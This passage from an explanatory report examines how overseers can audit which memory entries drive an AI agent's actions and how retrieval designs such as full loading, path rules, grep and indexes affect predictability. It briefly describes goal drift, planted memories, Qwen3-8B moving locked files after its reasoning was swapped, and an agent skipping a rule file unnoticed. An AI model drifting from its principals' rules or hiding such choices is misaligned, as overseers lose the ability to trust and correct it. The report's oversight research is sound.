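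Pan and colleagues use a language model to rewrite the memory entry, removing the suspect instruction and keeping the harmless facts. This helps when one entry mixes the two, but the result then depends on the rewrite. Deleting the entry is simpler, although the auditor has to decide whether another entry should take its place. Removing it only from the context leaves the model with one entry fewer and shows what effect the text had. To see what would happen if the operator removed the entry for good, the auditor can delete it from the store and search again, which lets the next-ranked entry in.

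Testing one step took about 15 continuations, because the agents in this study retrieved four memories at a time and the researchers repeated every comparison three times. For live use, they trained a model to predict the results without reruns. On a benchmark of planted memories where about 4% of the retrieved entries caused drift, the model caught 55% of those entries and wrongly flagged 10% of the rest. At those rates, about four in five flagged entries would be false alarms, so the predictions are more useful for choosing which entries to test than for concluding that an entry caused drift.

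The repeats are necessary because a language model can respond differently to the same input. In *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6.1 Sol switched between right and wrong answers on 3% of control questions when nothing had changed. Suppose the purchasing agent picks the cheapest supplier 90% of the time, with or without the note. A run with the note and a run without it will then differ 18% of the time by chance, and a majority vote over three such pairs will show a false effect 9% of the time. If removing the note instead lowers the rate to 60%, the auditor needs about 30 runs with the note and 30 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

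Removing any text can have side effects. When Yuan and colleagues covered random lines in a document, between 3.7% and 10.1% of answers changed. An auditor should therefore also remove an irrelevant entry of similar length and see how often that changes the action.

### Copies that cover for each other

If an agent receives the same rule twice, removing one copy may change nothing. Yuan and colleagues measured this in long documents that repeat the same fact, for example in a chart and in a sentence about the chart. They took questions that a model had answered correctly and hid the passage that the benchmark listed as the source. Depending on the model, 76% to 94% of the answers stayed correct while another copy was visible, but only 20% to 53% stayed correct when the researchers hid every copy they knew of. This means that 41% to 56% of the answers depended on the fact but did not change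 when one passage was hidden. The test covered only 25 to 32 answers per model, but the effect was large in all four models.

An agent's memory is likely to contain copies too. The agent might write the rule about Dana in a daily note and again in a summary. Because OpenClaw's chunks overlap, one search can return the same sentence twice. An auditor who removed one chunk and saw no change could wrongly conclude that the rule had no influence.

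The remedy is to remove all the copies together. Yuan and colleagues had a model write out the fact, look for passages that might repeat it and check each one. Hiding the passages it found produced 78% of the additional effect of hiding every known copy. But the method missed nearly half of the pages that contained copies, so an unchanged answer still does not prove that the fact was irrelevant.

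No removal test can show which copy the model relied on, because the results would be the same whichever copy it used. An overseer often only wants to know whether the agent acted on the approval rule, not which file the rule came from.

### Effects that arrive later

An entry may shape a plan that the agent makes at step 6 and carries out at step 20. If the auditor removes the entry just before step 20, the plan is still in the context and the agent will probably follow it.

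*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents could move log files, some of which were locked. The researchers replaced an agent's written reasoning with reasoning from a version of the task where the file was unlocked. Qwen3-8B then moved the locked file in 43 of 114 cases, though it never did so with its own reasoning. In a variant where the lock changed during the task, altering the earlier history while keeping the reasoning fixed changed the agent's decision in at most two cases.

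The auditor therefore has to go back to the step where the entry first arrived and rerun everything after it. This takes longer and gives the two runs more chances to diverge by accident. If the agent has also saved a new note based on the entry, the entry can still influence later sessions after the operator deletes it.

### Scoring each part of the history

Some methods avoid rerunning the agent. A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of its context, so software can calculate how likely the recorded action was with and without a given part of the history. Keeping the action fixed removes the randomness between runs, but the auditor needs access to the model's probabilities.

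Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, reveal the history to the model one part at a time and score each part by

gain = log p(action, given the history including this part) − log p(action, given the history before it)

They then test individual sentences in the highest-scoring parts. One of their eight constructed cases is a small example of goal drift. A family's financial assistant strongly favors frugality at first. The user ignores its advice, buys an expensive gaming laptop and reports that the purchase saved money and brought in extra income. When the user later asks about a $1,000 chair, the assistant recommends it. The user's report about the laptop got the highest score. An overseer would want this kind of explanation, but eight cases are too few to show how often the method is right.

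Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, provide a larger test, with 1,351 records of agents at work. Each record has a label for the main cause of one action, such as a user's instruction, a tool's output or a stored memory. The gain method ranked the labelled cause first in 36.9% of cases. Leave-one-out, which removes one part and keeps all the others, did so in 53.7%. Its accuracy depended heavily on how far the cause was from the action:

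| Action to explain | Cause immediately before it | Cause further back |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe action | 85.2% | 36.8% |
| Refusal for safety reasons | 94.6% | 44.6% |
| Ordinary task action | 100% | 12.0% |

The 100% is not impressive, because those records usually contained only two candidates. The drop in every row would be expected if later steps pass on the influence of earlier ones, since leave-one-out keeps those later steps in place. The gain method did better on ordinary actions with distant causes (46.9%) but much worse on refusals, where it was right 15.4% of the time overall.

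Language models helped write the labels, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some actions have other plausible explanations. Even so, the scores are too low for an auditor to treat the top-ranked entry as the cause without testing it.

### Sharing credit between entries

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, handles copies better than a single removal does. Imagine adding the entries to the context one at a time, in every possible order. An entry's Shapley value is the average change in the outcome when it is added. For n entries, where v(S) is the expected outcome when the model receives the set S, the value of entry i is

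φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the entries in S come before i.

Suppose the purchasing agent receives two notes, A and B, and v is how often it chooses a reliable supplier. In the first row below, both notes contain the delivery-record rule. In the second, A is an instruction to use only approved suppliers and B is the list of those suppliers, so neither note helps without the other.

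| Notes | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Drop if A is removed | Shapley value of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies | 20% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 points | 30 points |
| Two halves | 20% | 20% | 20% | 80% | 60 points | 30 points |

With two copies, A adds 60 points if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, for an average of 30. With two halves, A adds nothing if it comes first and 60 points if it comes second, so the average is also 30. In both rows, the values of A and B add up to the full 60-point effect. A removal test would give the copies no credit and the halves 60 points each, for a total of 120.

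*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) includes a similar case with three AI agents working together. Averaging over combinations gave them credits of 3, 11 and 0, while removing one agent at a time gave 0, 8 and 0.

A Shapley value of 30 does not show whether deleting A would be harmless or would undo the whole effect, so an auditor needs the result of the removal test as well. Copies of an entry also divide the credit between them. Yuan and colleagues found this with ContextCite, which estimates contributions from random removals. When copies were present, the passage listed as the source received about a third of its usual score, and all the copies together received roughly the usual amount. An auditor who looked only at high-scoring entries could miss a rule that the agent had saved five times.

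The number of combinations doubles with every entry, from 32 for five entries to more than a million for twenty, and each combination may need several runs. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that exact calculation is feasible only for a few documents, so researchers usually sample. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) finds that leave-one-out is a reasonable choice when computing power is limited, but is less accurate and less robust.

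### What an ordinary log leaves undetermined

An operator might try to avoid reruns by using the retrieval log. If the log records which entries the agent received for each task and whether the agent succeeded, the operator should be able to estimate how much each entry helps on average. Systems that rank memories by learned credit rely on such estimates.

Behnam (2026), in *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined*, proved that such a log can fail to determine the value of any entry. The simplest case has four entries, and the agent receives each of the six possible pairs once. Suppose the expected success rate is a baseline, which is the rate with no memories, plus the values of the two entries:

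success = baseline + value of first entry + value of second entry

There are six results and only five unknown numbers, which looks like enough. But add any number s to all four values and subtract 2s from the baseline:

(baseline − 2s) + (first value + s) + (second value + s) = baseline + first value + second value

Every prediction is unchanged, so the log cannot distinguish the old numbers from the new ones. For example, all three rows below predict a success rate of 0.6 for A and B together, 0.7 for A and C, and 0.5 for A and D:

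| s | Baseline | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

Entry D is useless in the first row, helpful in the second and harmful in the third. Logging more of the same pairs would not resolve this. The same ambiguity arises whenever every search returns k entries, because adding s to each entry's effect can be offset by subtracting ks from the baseline. Behnam shows that the ambiguity remains when entries also affect the outcome jointly.

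The log in this example does determine the differences between entries, since C is 0.1 better than A in every row. A system that ranks by learned credit could therefore put these four entries in the right order without being able to establish whether the best one helps.

Two other common arrangements can also hide the differences. In the first, each question has its own store. If a question has ten memories and the agent answers it once, the log contains one result for ten unknown values and can determine at most one. In the second, a search always returns two entries together. Raising one entry's value and lowering the other's by the same amount leaves every prediction unchanged, so the log can determine only their total. Behnam identifies this as the source of the undeserved credit that Yang and colleagues called the memory-reward trap.

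Files that the agent loads in full have a similar problem. If `MEMORY.md` is in the context for every task, its value can't be separated from the baseline, however many searches the log contains.

Behnam checked 14 standard memory benchmarks at each number of results they use, 55 configurations in all. No memory's value could be determined from the log in any of them. Every configuration kept the number of results fixed within each store, and 12 of the benchmarks also gave each question, document or conversation its own store. This does not invalidate the benchmarks' accuracy scores, because their designers wanted to measure answers, not the value of individual memories.

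The theorem applies when an entry's average value is inferred from a log collected without intervention, in which every search returned the same number of entries, k. It does not rule out tracing a particular action, because an auditor can remove one entry from a recorded step and rerun it with k − 1 entries, a case the log does not contain. The theorem also does not apply to random removals, like those ContextCite uses, because they vary the number of entries.

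OpenClaw's logs may not meet the theorem's condition either, because its minimum score can make a search return fewer results than usual. But those searches may also come from unusual tasks, so comparing them with the others could be misleading.

### Varying what the agent receives

In the four-entry example, if the agent had received a single entry in one task, only one row of the table could match the result, because the prediction for that task would change by s. If pairs of entries can have joint effects, the log needs lists of at least three different lengths.

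In real searches, varying the number of results is not enough. Behnam pooled the memories for 300 questions from the benchmark HotpotQA into one store of 2,971, and ran each question 24 times with three, five or eight results. The log determined only 0.1% of the values. For any one question, the top three results are always among the top five, and the top five among the top eight. The first-ranked entry appears every time, so it is hard to separate from the baseline.

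Behnam's method, LEDGER, also changes which entries the agent receives. It takes the 20 memories most similar to the query, then fills about 40% of the places in the results with those that past searches have returned least often and the rest with the most similar. LEDGER estimates determined values with confidence intervals and marks the others as undetermined. This way of choosing entries raised the share of determined values from 0.001 to 0.797.

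The change lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by 2.6 percentage points (95% interval 0.9 to 4.2). Most of the harm was to questions for which ordinary search had already found all the evidence, and accuracy on those fell by 6.9 points. On LoCoMo, where ordinary search found only 24% of the evidence, accuracy rose by 2.7 points. The gain in determined values may also be smaller elsewhere. In a test on three of the audited benchmarks, the shares were 46%, 13% and 8%, all below the minimums Behnam set in advance.

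A small average loss could be unacceptable for an agent that spends money. If LEDGER put a neglected note about office furniture in the approval rule's place, the agent might pay an invoice without asking. An operator could avoid this by running the experiment on a copy of the agent that cannot make payments.

Even when an entry's value can be determined, it may not measure the entry's causal effect. The search chooses entries to suit the query, so an entry that it returns mostly for easy tasks will look valuable. In simulated logs where Behnam knew the true values, LEDGER's estimates for the memories it reported had a correlation of 0.89 with those values, while retrieval frequency had a correlation of only 0.12. OpenClaw promotes notes to `MEMORY.md` partly by how often searches return them, and the low correlation is a reason to be cautious about doing so.

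### Delivering entries at random

Randomising which entries the model receives deals with the problem of easy tasks. In *Causal Memory Policy*, Behnam and Wang (2026) reserve some places in the context for entries chosen at random, with known probabilities. An entry's effect is then the average outcome when it was delivered this way minus the average outcome when it was not.

They randomise delivery because removing entries from the store often has no effect. For a given query,

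effect of storing an entry = chance that the search returns it × effect once the model receives it

If the search never retrieves an entry, an experiment on the store will find no effect from it, however useful its text would have been. In Behnam and Wang's tests, the search never returned 54% of the memories needed to answer questions from LongMemEval, or 67% of those for LoCoMo. When they randomly removed entries from the store, 52.2% of the removals left the retrieved text unchanged.

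Estimates from randomising the store scored 0.54 at separating needed memories from the rest, and estimates from randomising delivery scored 0.66, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The improvement is modest partly because, with 90 questions, two reserved places and 32 candidates, each entry is delivered at random only five or six times. If the agent succeeds about half the time, the standard error of each estimate is about 0.22, larger than many real effects would be. Many questions also needed several memories at once. The agent answered only about 20% of these correctly when any needed memory was missing and 73% when it had them all, so adding a single missing memory often made no visible difference.

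The researchers also made sure the needed memories were among the candidates. Three practical rules for choosing candidates from the store found almost none of those memories, so without a better rule an operator would fill most of the random places with irrelevant notes.

Averaging over many kinds of task also hides how much a memory matters for a particular question. On LoCoMo, most of the needed memories mattered for only one question in thirty. Estimates for a specific question scored 0.78 at identifying the memories it needed, compared with 0.58 for estimates averaged over all questions. No average over past questions was much use for predicting which memories would help with new ones. Behnam and Wang therefore do not recommend using these estimates to decide what to delete.

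Average values, like retrievability scores, are low for rules that seldom apply, so an operator who removed low-value entries might delete a safety rule that prevents a rare bad payment. It makes more sense to measure such a rule's effect in the situations it covers. *ConMem* (2026) does something similar before an agent saves a memory, by comparing responses with and without it in three constructed situations, where the memory should help, is irrelevant, or would be a mistake to apply. For the rule about Dana, an auditor could use a request for a quote, a question about delivery times, and a quote to a customer whose prices Dana has already approved. Placing the rule directly in the context would show whether the agent follows it, and repeating the test with the agent's own search would show whether the search retrieves it.

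## Would simpler retrieval make the memory readable again?

Testing the effect of one entry requires copies of the agent, repeated runs and well-chosen situations. It might be easier to replace the ranking with a selection method that a person can follow, so that reading the files shows roughly what the model will receive. A developer could load the whole memory every time, select entries by fixed rules, let the agent search the files for words, or give the model a short index and let it pick which files to open.

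Claude Code combines several of these designs, and Anthropic documents how they work. People write standing instructions in files named `CLAUDE.md`. The agent keeps its own notes, which Anthropic calls auto memory, in a separate folder. Both are Markdown files that the user can read and edit.

### Loading everything

When a session starts, Claude Code loads every `CLAUDE.md` file in the current folder and the folders above it. According to Anthropic's documentation, the model gets each file in full, unless the file is larger than 4 MiB, in which case the model gets none of it. A command lists what has loaded. If the rule about Dana is in one of these files, an overseer can be almost certain that the model has the rule when it writes to Henderson, however the user words the request. New notes about Henderson cannot push the rule out, and updating an embedding model cannot lower its rank.

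The file still differs slightly from the context because Claude Code strips out HTML comments, which are notes meant for human readers, before it loads the text. If someone had put "except for repeat orders" in a comment beside the rule, a person reading the file would see an exception that was missing from the model's context.

The overseer can predict what text the model receives, but not whether the model will follow it. Anthropic recommends keeping each file under 200 lines because Claude follows longer files less consistently, and warns that Claude may choose arbitrarily between conflicting instructions. If a file contains both "always ask" and "never ask", the overseer knows that the model receives both instructions, but not which one it will follow.

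Size is the main limit on loading all the notes into context. The agent described earlier, which writes 2,000 tokens of notes a day, has 730,000 tokens after a year. That is more than three times a 200,000-token context window and nearly three quarters of a million-token one. A task with 20 model calls would process 14.6 million tokens of notes, although caching makes repeated text cheaper. Anthropic's *Memory tool* recommends fetching memories on demand because loading everything at once would overwhelm the context in long-running work. *Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) mentions "context rot", in which performance can decline as a context fills up, and cites earlier research on how models use long contexts. A rule in a long context can therefore have less influence than it would in a short file.

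### Fixed rules

A developer can keep the context smaller by stating exactly when an entry should load. In Claude Code, a rule file can list path patterns, and the rule loads when the agent reads or edits a file that matches one. If the rule about Dana had the pattern `quotes/**`, it would load whenever the agent opened a file in the quotes folder.

An overseer can tell from the text when an instruction file will load, because the condition for loading it is written at the top of the file. Claude Code can also log which instruction files loaded, when and why. The logged reason is reliable because it is the condition that the software applied.

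But someone has to foresee when the rule will matter. If the agent answers Henderson by email without opening a file in the quotes folder, the rule does not load. Small errors can also change what loads without changing the wording of any instruction. A malformed pattern matches nothing, and if the software cannot parse the block that contains the patterns, it ignores the block and loads the rule in every session.

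The presence of one file can also determine whether the agent reads another. By default, Claude Code reads a project's `AGENTS.md`, an instruction file that several coding agents share, only if there is no `CLAUDE.md` or `CLAUDE.local.md` in the current folder or any folder above it. A developer who adds a `CLAUDE.local.md` with one personal preference therefore stops the agent from reading any of `AGENTS.md`. An overseer who knows this rule can predict the effect, but would not learn the rule by reading either file.

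Choosing memory entries before the task is known can fail badly. In *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, Lorica (2026) describes a result from Continual-ARC, a benchmark of recurring puzzles. One agent framework had stored a rule for every recurring puzzle, but it automatically selected six memory entries before seeing each task. The right rule was among the six on only 40 of the 154 occasions when it was available, or 26%.

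### Searching the files for words

Another option is to give the agent the search tools that programmers use, such as grep, which prints every line containing a given piece of text. The agent chooses the text, reads the matching lines, then opens a file or tries other words. The agent in *Keyword search is all you need* (2026) works this way, starting with broad or narrow searches and adjusting them based on the results.

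The argument that file search makes retrieval traceable seems to come from Ben Sabic and the cloud company Vercel. Sabic's *Replace Your Vector Pipeline with bash* describes a developer trying to find out why an embedding search scored the wrong chunk 0.82 and the right one 0.79. The cause could be the chunk boundary, the embedding model or the similarity threshold. The longer version, Vercel's *Build knowledge agents without embeddings*, contrasts this with a file search that went wrong. The developer can see in the log that the agent searched the documentation for "pricing", opened the page on enterprise plans and used the wrong section. The developer can then correct the page or change how the agent searches. The article was online by March 20, 2026, when Avendaño (2026) linked to it in a forum post of the same title.

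sysdesign-wiki's *Traceability of retrieval*, a reference page that credits Vercel with the idea, breaks it into three properties. A person can understand each logged action, anyone with the same files can repeat it, and a mistake points to something specific to fix.

The argument is right that keyword search makes the reason for a result easy to check. If a line came back because it contains "pricing", anyone can confirm that by reading the line, but reading a chunk does not explain why it scored 0.82. Vercel exaggerates when it calls the path from question to answer in an embedding system untraceable, since a full retrieval log would show which chunk the model received and which chunks ranked below it. But the log would not explain the 0.03 difference in score in a way that would help a person predict the next search.

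File search also helps an overseer because whether a line contains "price" does not depend on the rest of the store. New notes, the line's age and any learned credit cannot stop it from matching. This protects an entry only if the agent reads all the matches. The grep tool that Sen and colleagues tested sorted its results by number of matches, so an entry's rank again depended on the other entries. An agent that gets 400 matching lines may also stop reading after the first few.

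### The words the agent doesn't try

Exact matching is easy to understand, but it misses text that expresses the same idea in different words, as the synonyms in the LIMIT test showed. Vercel's example search, "pricing", would miss the rule "Check with Dana before giving any customer a price" because the rule doesn't contain "pricing". Sen and colleagues write that grep retrieves nothing if the agent never guesses a distinctive piece of the text. Embedding search can find paraphrases, but it also returns passages that only share a topic.

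A capable agent can compensate by searching for "price", "quote", "discount" and "approval" in turn. It may also use general knowledge to search for "allergy" when the user asks for a macaron recipe. But it would need some reason to suspect that a relevant note exists.

Repeated searching also costs money. Across the benchmarks in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026), finding files took about 43% of agents' turns and 28% of the cost. Agents needed 3 to 6 search turns per run when the files had plain names and sat in one folder, but 7 to 16 when they had random identifiers for names and sat in nested folders. Renaming or moving files can therefore change how an agent searches even if their text stays the same.

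### Does file search give worse answers?

Sen and colleagues compared grep with embedding search on 116 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark of long chat histories. They tested five models in ten combinations of model and harness, the software that runs a model and its tools. The harnesses were Chronos, which the researchers built, and the command-line agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. In one set of runs, the search results went straight into the context. In the other, the software wrote them to a file that the agent had to open or search. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some combinations and the average over all ten.

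| Harness and model | Embeddings, in context | Grep, in context | Embeddings, in a file | Grep, in a file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos with Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.6 | 93.1 | 81.9 | 80.2 |
| Chronos with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 62.9 | 86.2 | 72.4 | 85.3 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0 | 76.7 | 79.3 | 68.1 |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 75.9 | 93.1 | 67.2 | 55.2 |
| Average of all ten | 72.5 | 83.8 | 72.4 | 72.5 |

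How the text reached the model mattered about as much as the search method. With results in the context, grep led in all ten combinations, by 11 points on average. With results in a file, each method led in five combinations, and the averages were almost equal.

These figures are less reliable than they look. Every Chronos run began with 15 results from an embedding search already in the context, so the Chronos scores for grep do not measure grep alone. A second experiment varied the amount of irrelevant conversation. With the full history, its conditions appear to match those of the first, yet Opus 4.6 with grep in Claude Code scored 94.0%, up from 76.7%, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 81.9%, up from 55.2%. Haiku's gain is larger than any gap between the two search methods in the first experiment. In Chronos, embedding search led for three of the five models this time. It is safer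 to conclude that grep can compete with embedding search on this kind of question than that it is better.

Later tests used stronger models. *MemoryTax* (2026) compared three coding agents, which searched the raw history with their own tools, with four other methods: giving the model the full conversation, BM25, and the memory systems Mem0 and Zep. With Claude Opus 5.5, a coding agent called Pi answered every question that had a sound answer key, for less than half of what it cost to give the model the full conversation. The test used only one conversation from LoCoMo. In *The bitter lesson for agent memory*, a post on the blog of the company Hatchery, Kumar (2026) reports that an agent that searches its own event logs achieved the best results so far on all the major memory benchmarks. Vercel, which sells the environment in which the searches run, says that switching to file search cut the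 cost of summarizing a sales call from about $1.00 to $0.25 and improved the summaries, but it gives no measure of their quality.

*Filesystem-Based Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) compared folders that an agent had organized, unedited copies of the original text, and retrieval of chunks. None of the three consistently gave the best answers. Organizing a large store roughly halved the effort needed to find things, but better organization did not improve any agent's answers.

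Developers who replace embeddings with file search therefore don't seem to lose much accuracy on questions about the past. None of these comparisons separately tests the harder case, where a stored rule applies to a request that doesn't mention it.

### An index from which the model picks files

Claude Code's auto memory is built around an index called `MEMORY.md`. Each memory has its own topic file, and the index should have one line per entry. At the start of every conversation, the software loads the first 200 lines or 25KB of the index, whichever comes first. It does not load the topic files, which the model opens on demand with its ordinary file tools.

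Suppose the index contains these two lines:

- `pricing.md`: price list and current discounts
- `approvals.md`: who has to approve quotes, refunds and contracts

When the user asks for a quote for Henderson, the model reads the request and both lines together, much as a re-ranker reads a query and an entry. It could connect "quote" with the approvals file without searching. If it opens the whole file, it gets a rule together with its exceptions, which chunking might have separated. An index line can also contain the rule itself, so the model does not have to open a file.

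An overseer can see which part of the index loads by counting lines and bytes. An entry on line 201 is in the file but not in the context. If lines average more than about 125 characters, the index reaches the size limit before the line limit. When the agent writes an index that is too long, Claude Code saves it but returns an error with an instruction to shorten it, and the agent decides what to merge or drop. The limit also applies per conversation, not per task. If the agent hands part of its work to a subagent, a helper with its own context, the subagent usually does not receive the main conversation's auto memory. A subagent that drafts the quote might therefore never see the line about approvals.

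The main objection to this design is that the model can choose files only by their descriptions. *Agent memory as a file format* favours semantic search because it can find relevant pages directly by their content instead of their metadata. If the rule about Dana were in a file described as "notes from March", the model would have little reason to open it.

The index also needs upkeep. *Filesystem-Based Memory for LLM Agents* reports that the store became less organized as it grew, except when the strongest agent managed it. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes one remedy, "dreaming", a background process in which Claude rereads past sessions to correct and reorganize its notes. The news report *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026) describes two Claude models playing the video game *Pokémon Red* with memory files. Sonnet 3.7 wrote 413 files and spent much of its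 later effort searching them, while the newer Fable 5 kept nine and got further. The models differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not show that a smaller memory caused the better play. However, if an index had one line for each of the 413 files, Claude Code's limit would cut off 213 of them.

Anthropic also tested a more elaborate index, a wiki of linked pages that Claude builds from documents. Lorica reports that on questions about mergers that drew on several documents, answers using the wiki met 87% of the grading criteria, compared with 73% for search alone. The Korean summary *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026) gives a smaller difference, 61% against 53%, for 25 questions about company documents, where the model had both the wiki and search. It also reports no clear gain on a task where one document usually contained the answer. A wiki takes computing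 power to build and maintain, and Lorica notes that it can grow larger than the documents it summarizes. Whether such processing is worthwhile for strong models is disputed, since Kumar found that dreaming added nothing to searching the logs.

### The choice moves into the model

With file search or an index, the model decides what to retrieve. The log records that it searched for "Henderson" and opened `pricing.md`, but not why it left `approvals.md` closed. If asked, the model can give a sensible reason, such as that the request seemed routine. But the same network generates that explanation, which may not describe what produced the choice. The model might give the same explanation if a long context had led it to overlook the line listing the file.

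This is a step backwards in one respect, because a language model may choose different search words on another run. An embedding model is hard to interpret, but it always gives the same score for the same texts. Vercel's *Knowledge Agent Template* calls the results of file search deterministic, which is true of each command once the agent has written it, but not of the agent's decision to write that command.

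Behaviour can therefore still drift while the files stay the same. A new version of the model might search for different words or open fewer files, and so might the same model in different software. Opus 4.6 scored 93.1% with grep in Chronos and 76.7% in Claude Code. An agent that had come to prefer cheap suppliers could skip the file about delivery records, and in the log this would look like an ordinary attempt to save time. The same could happen with embedding search, because the model often writes the query there too.

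An index makes it easier to test how the model chooses which file to open. An auditor can reword one description, rerun the task several times and count how often the model opens the file. The results apply to that model and that kind of task, but the descriptions are sentences people can read, and the auditor can use the results to improve them.

### What the rule about Dana would tell an overseer

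For each design, the table shows what an overseer who knows how the software loads the files could predict from them before the agent sends its next quote.

| Design | What the overseer can predict | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Load the whole file | The model will have the rule | Context space, and weaker compliance as the file grows |
| Load by path | The model will have the rule if it opens a file in the quotes folder | Someone has to foresee every situation |
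| File search by the agent | "Price" will find the rule, and "pricing" and "Henderson" will not, but the agent could try any of them | Extra searches, and missed paraphrases |
| Index and topic files | The model will see the description, but may not open the file | Upkeep, and a limit on the number of entries |

Loading the whole file is the only one of these designs that lets an overseer predict which notes reach the model without also predicting the task or the model's choices. Loading a year of notes this way is impractical, but few of those notes are binding rules. Fifty rules of 30 tokens each take up 1,500 tokens, about 0.2% of the year's notes. An operator could load the rules every time and leave past prices and meeting notes to whichever search performs best. Anthropic recommends a hook for any action that must never happen without approval. A hook is code that can block the action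 whatever the model decides.
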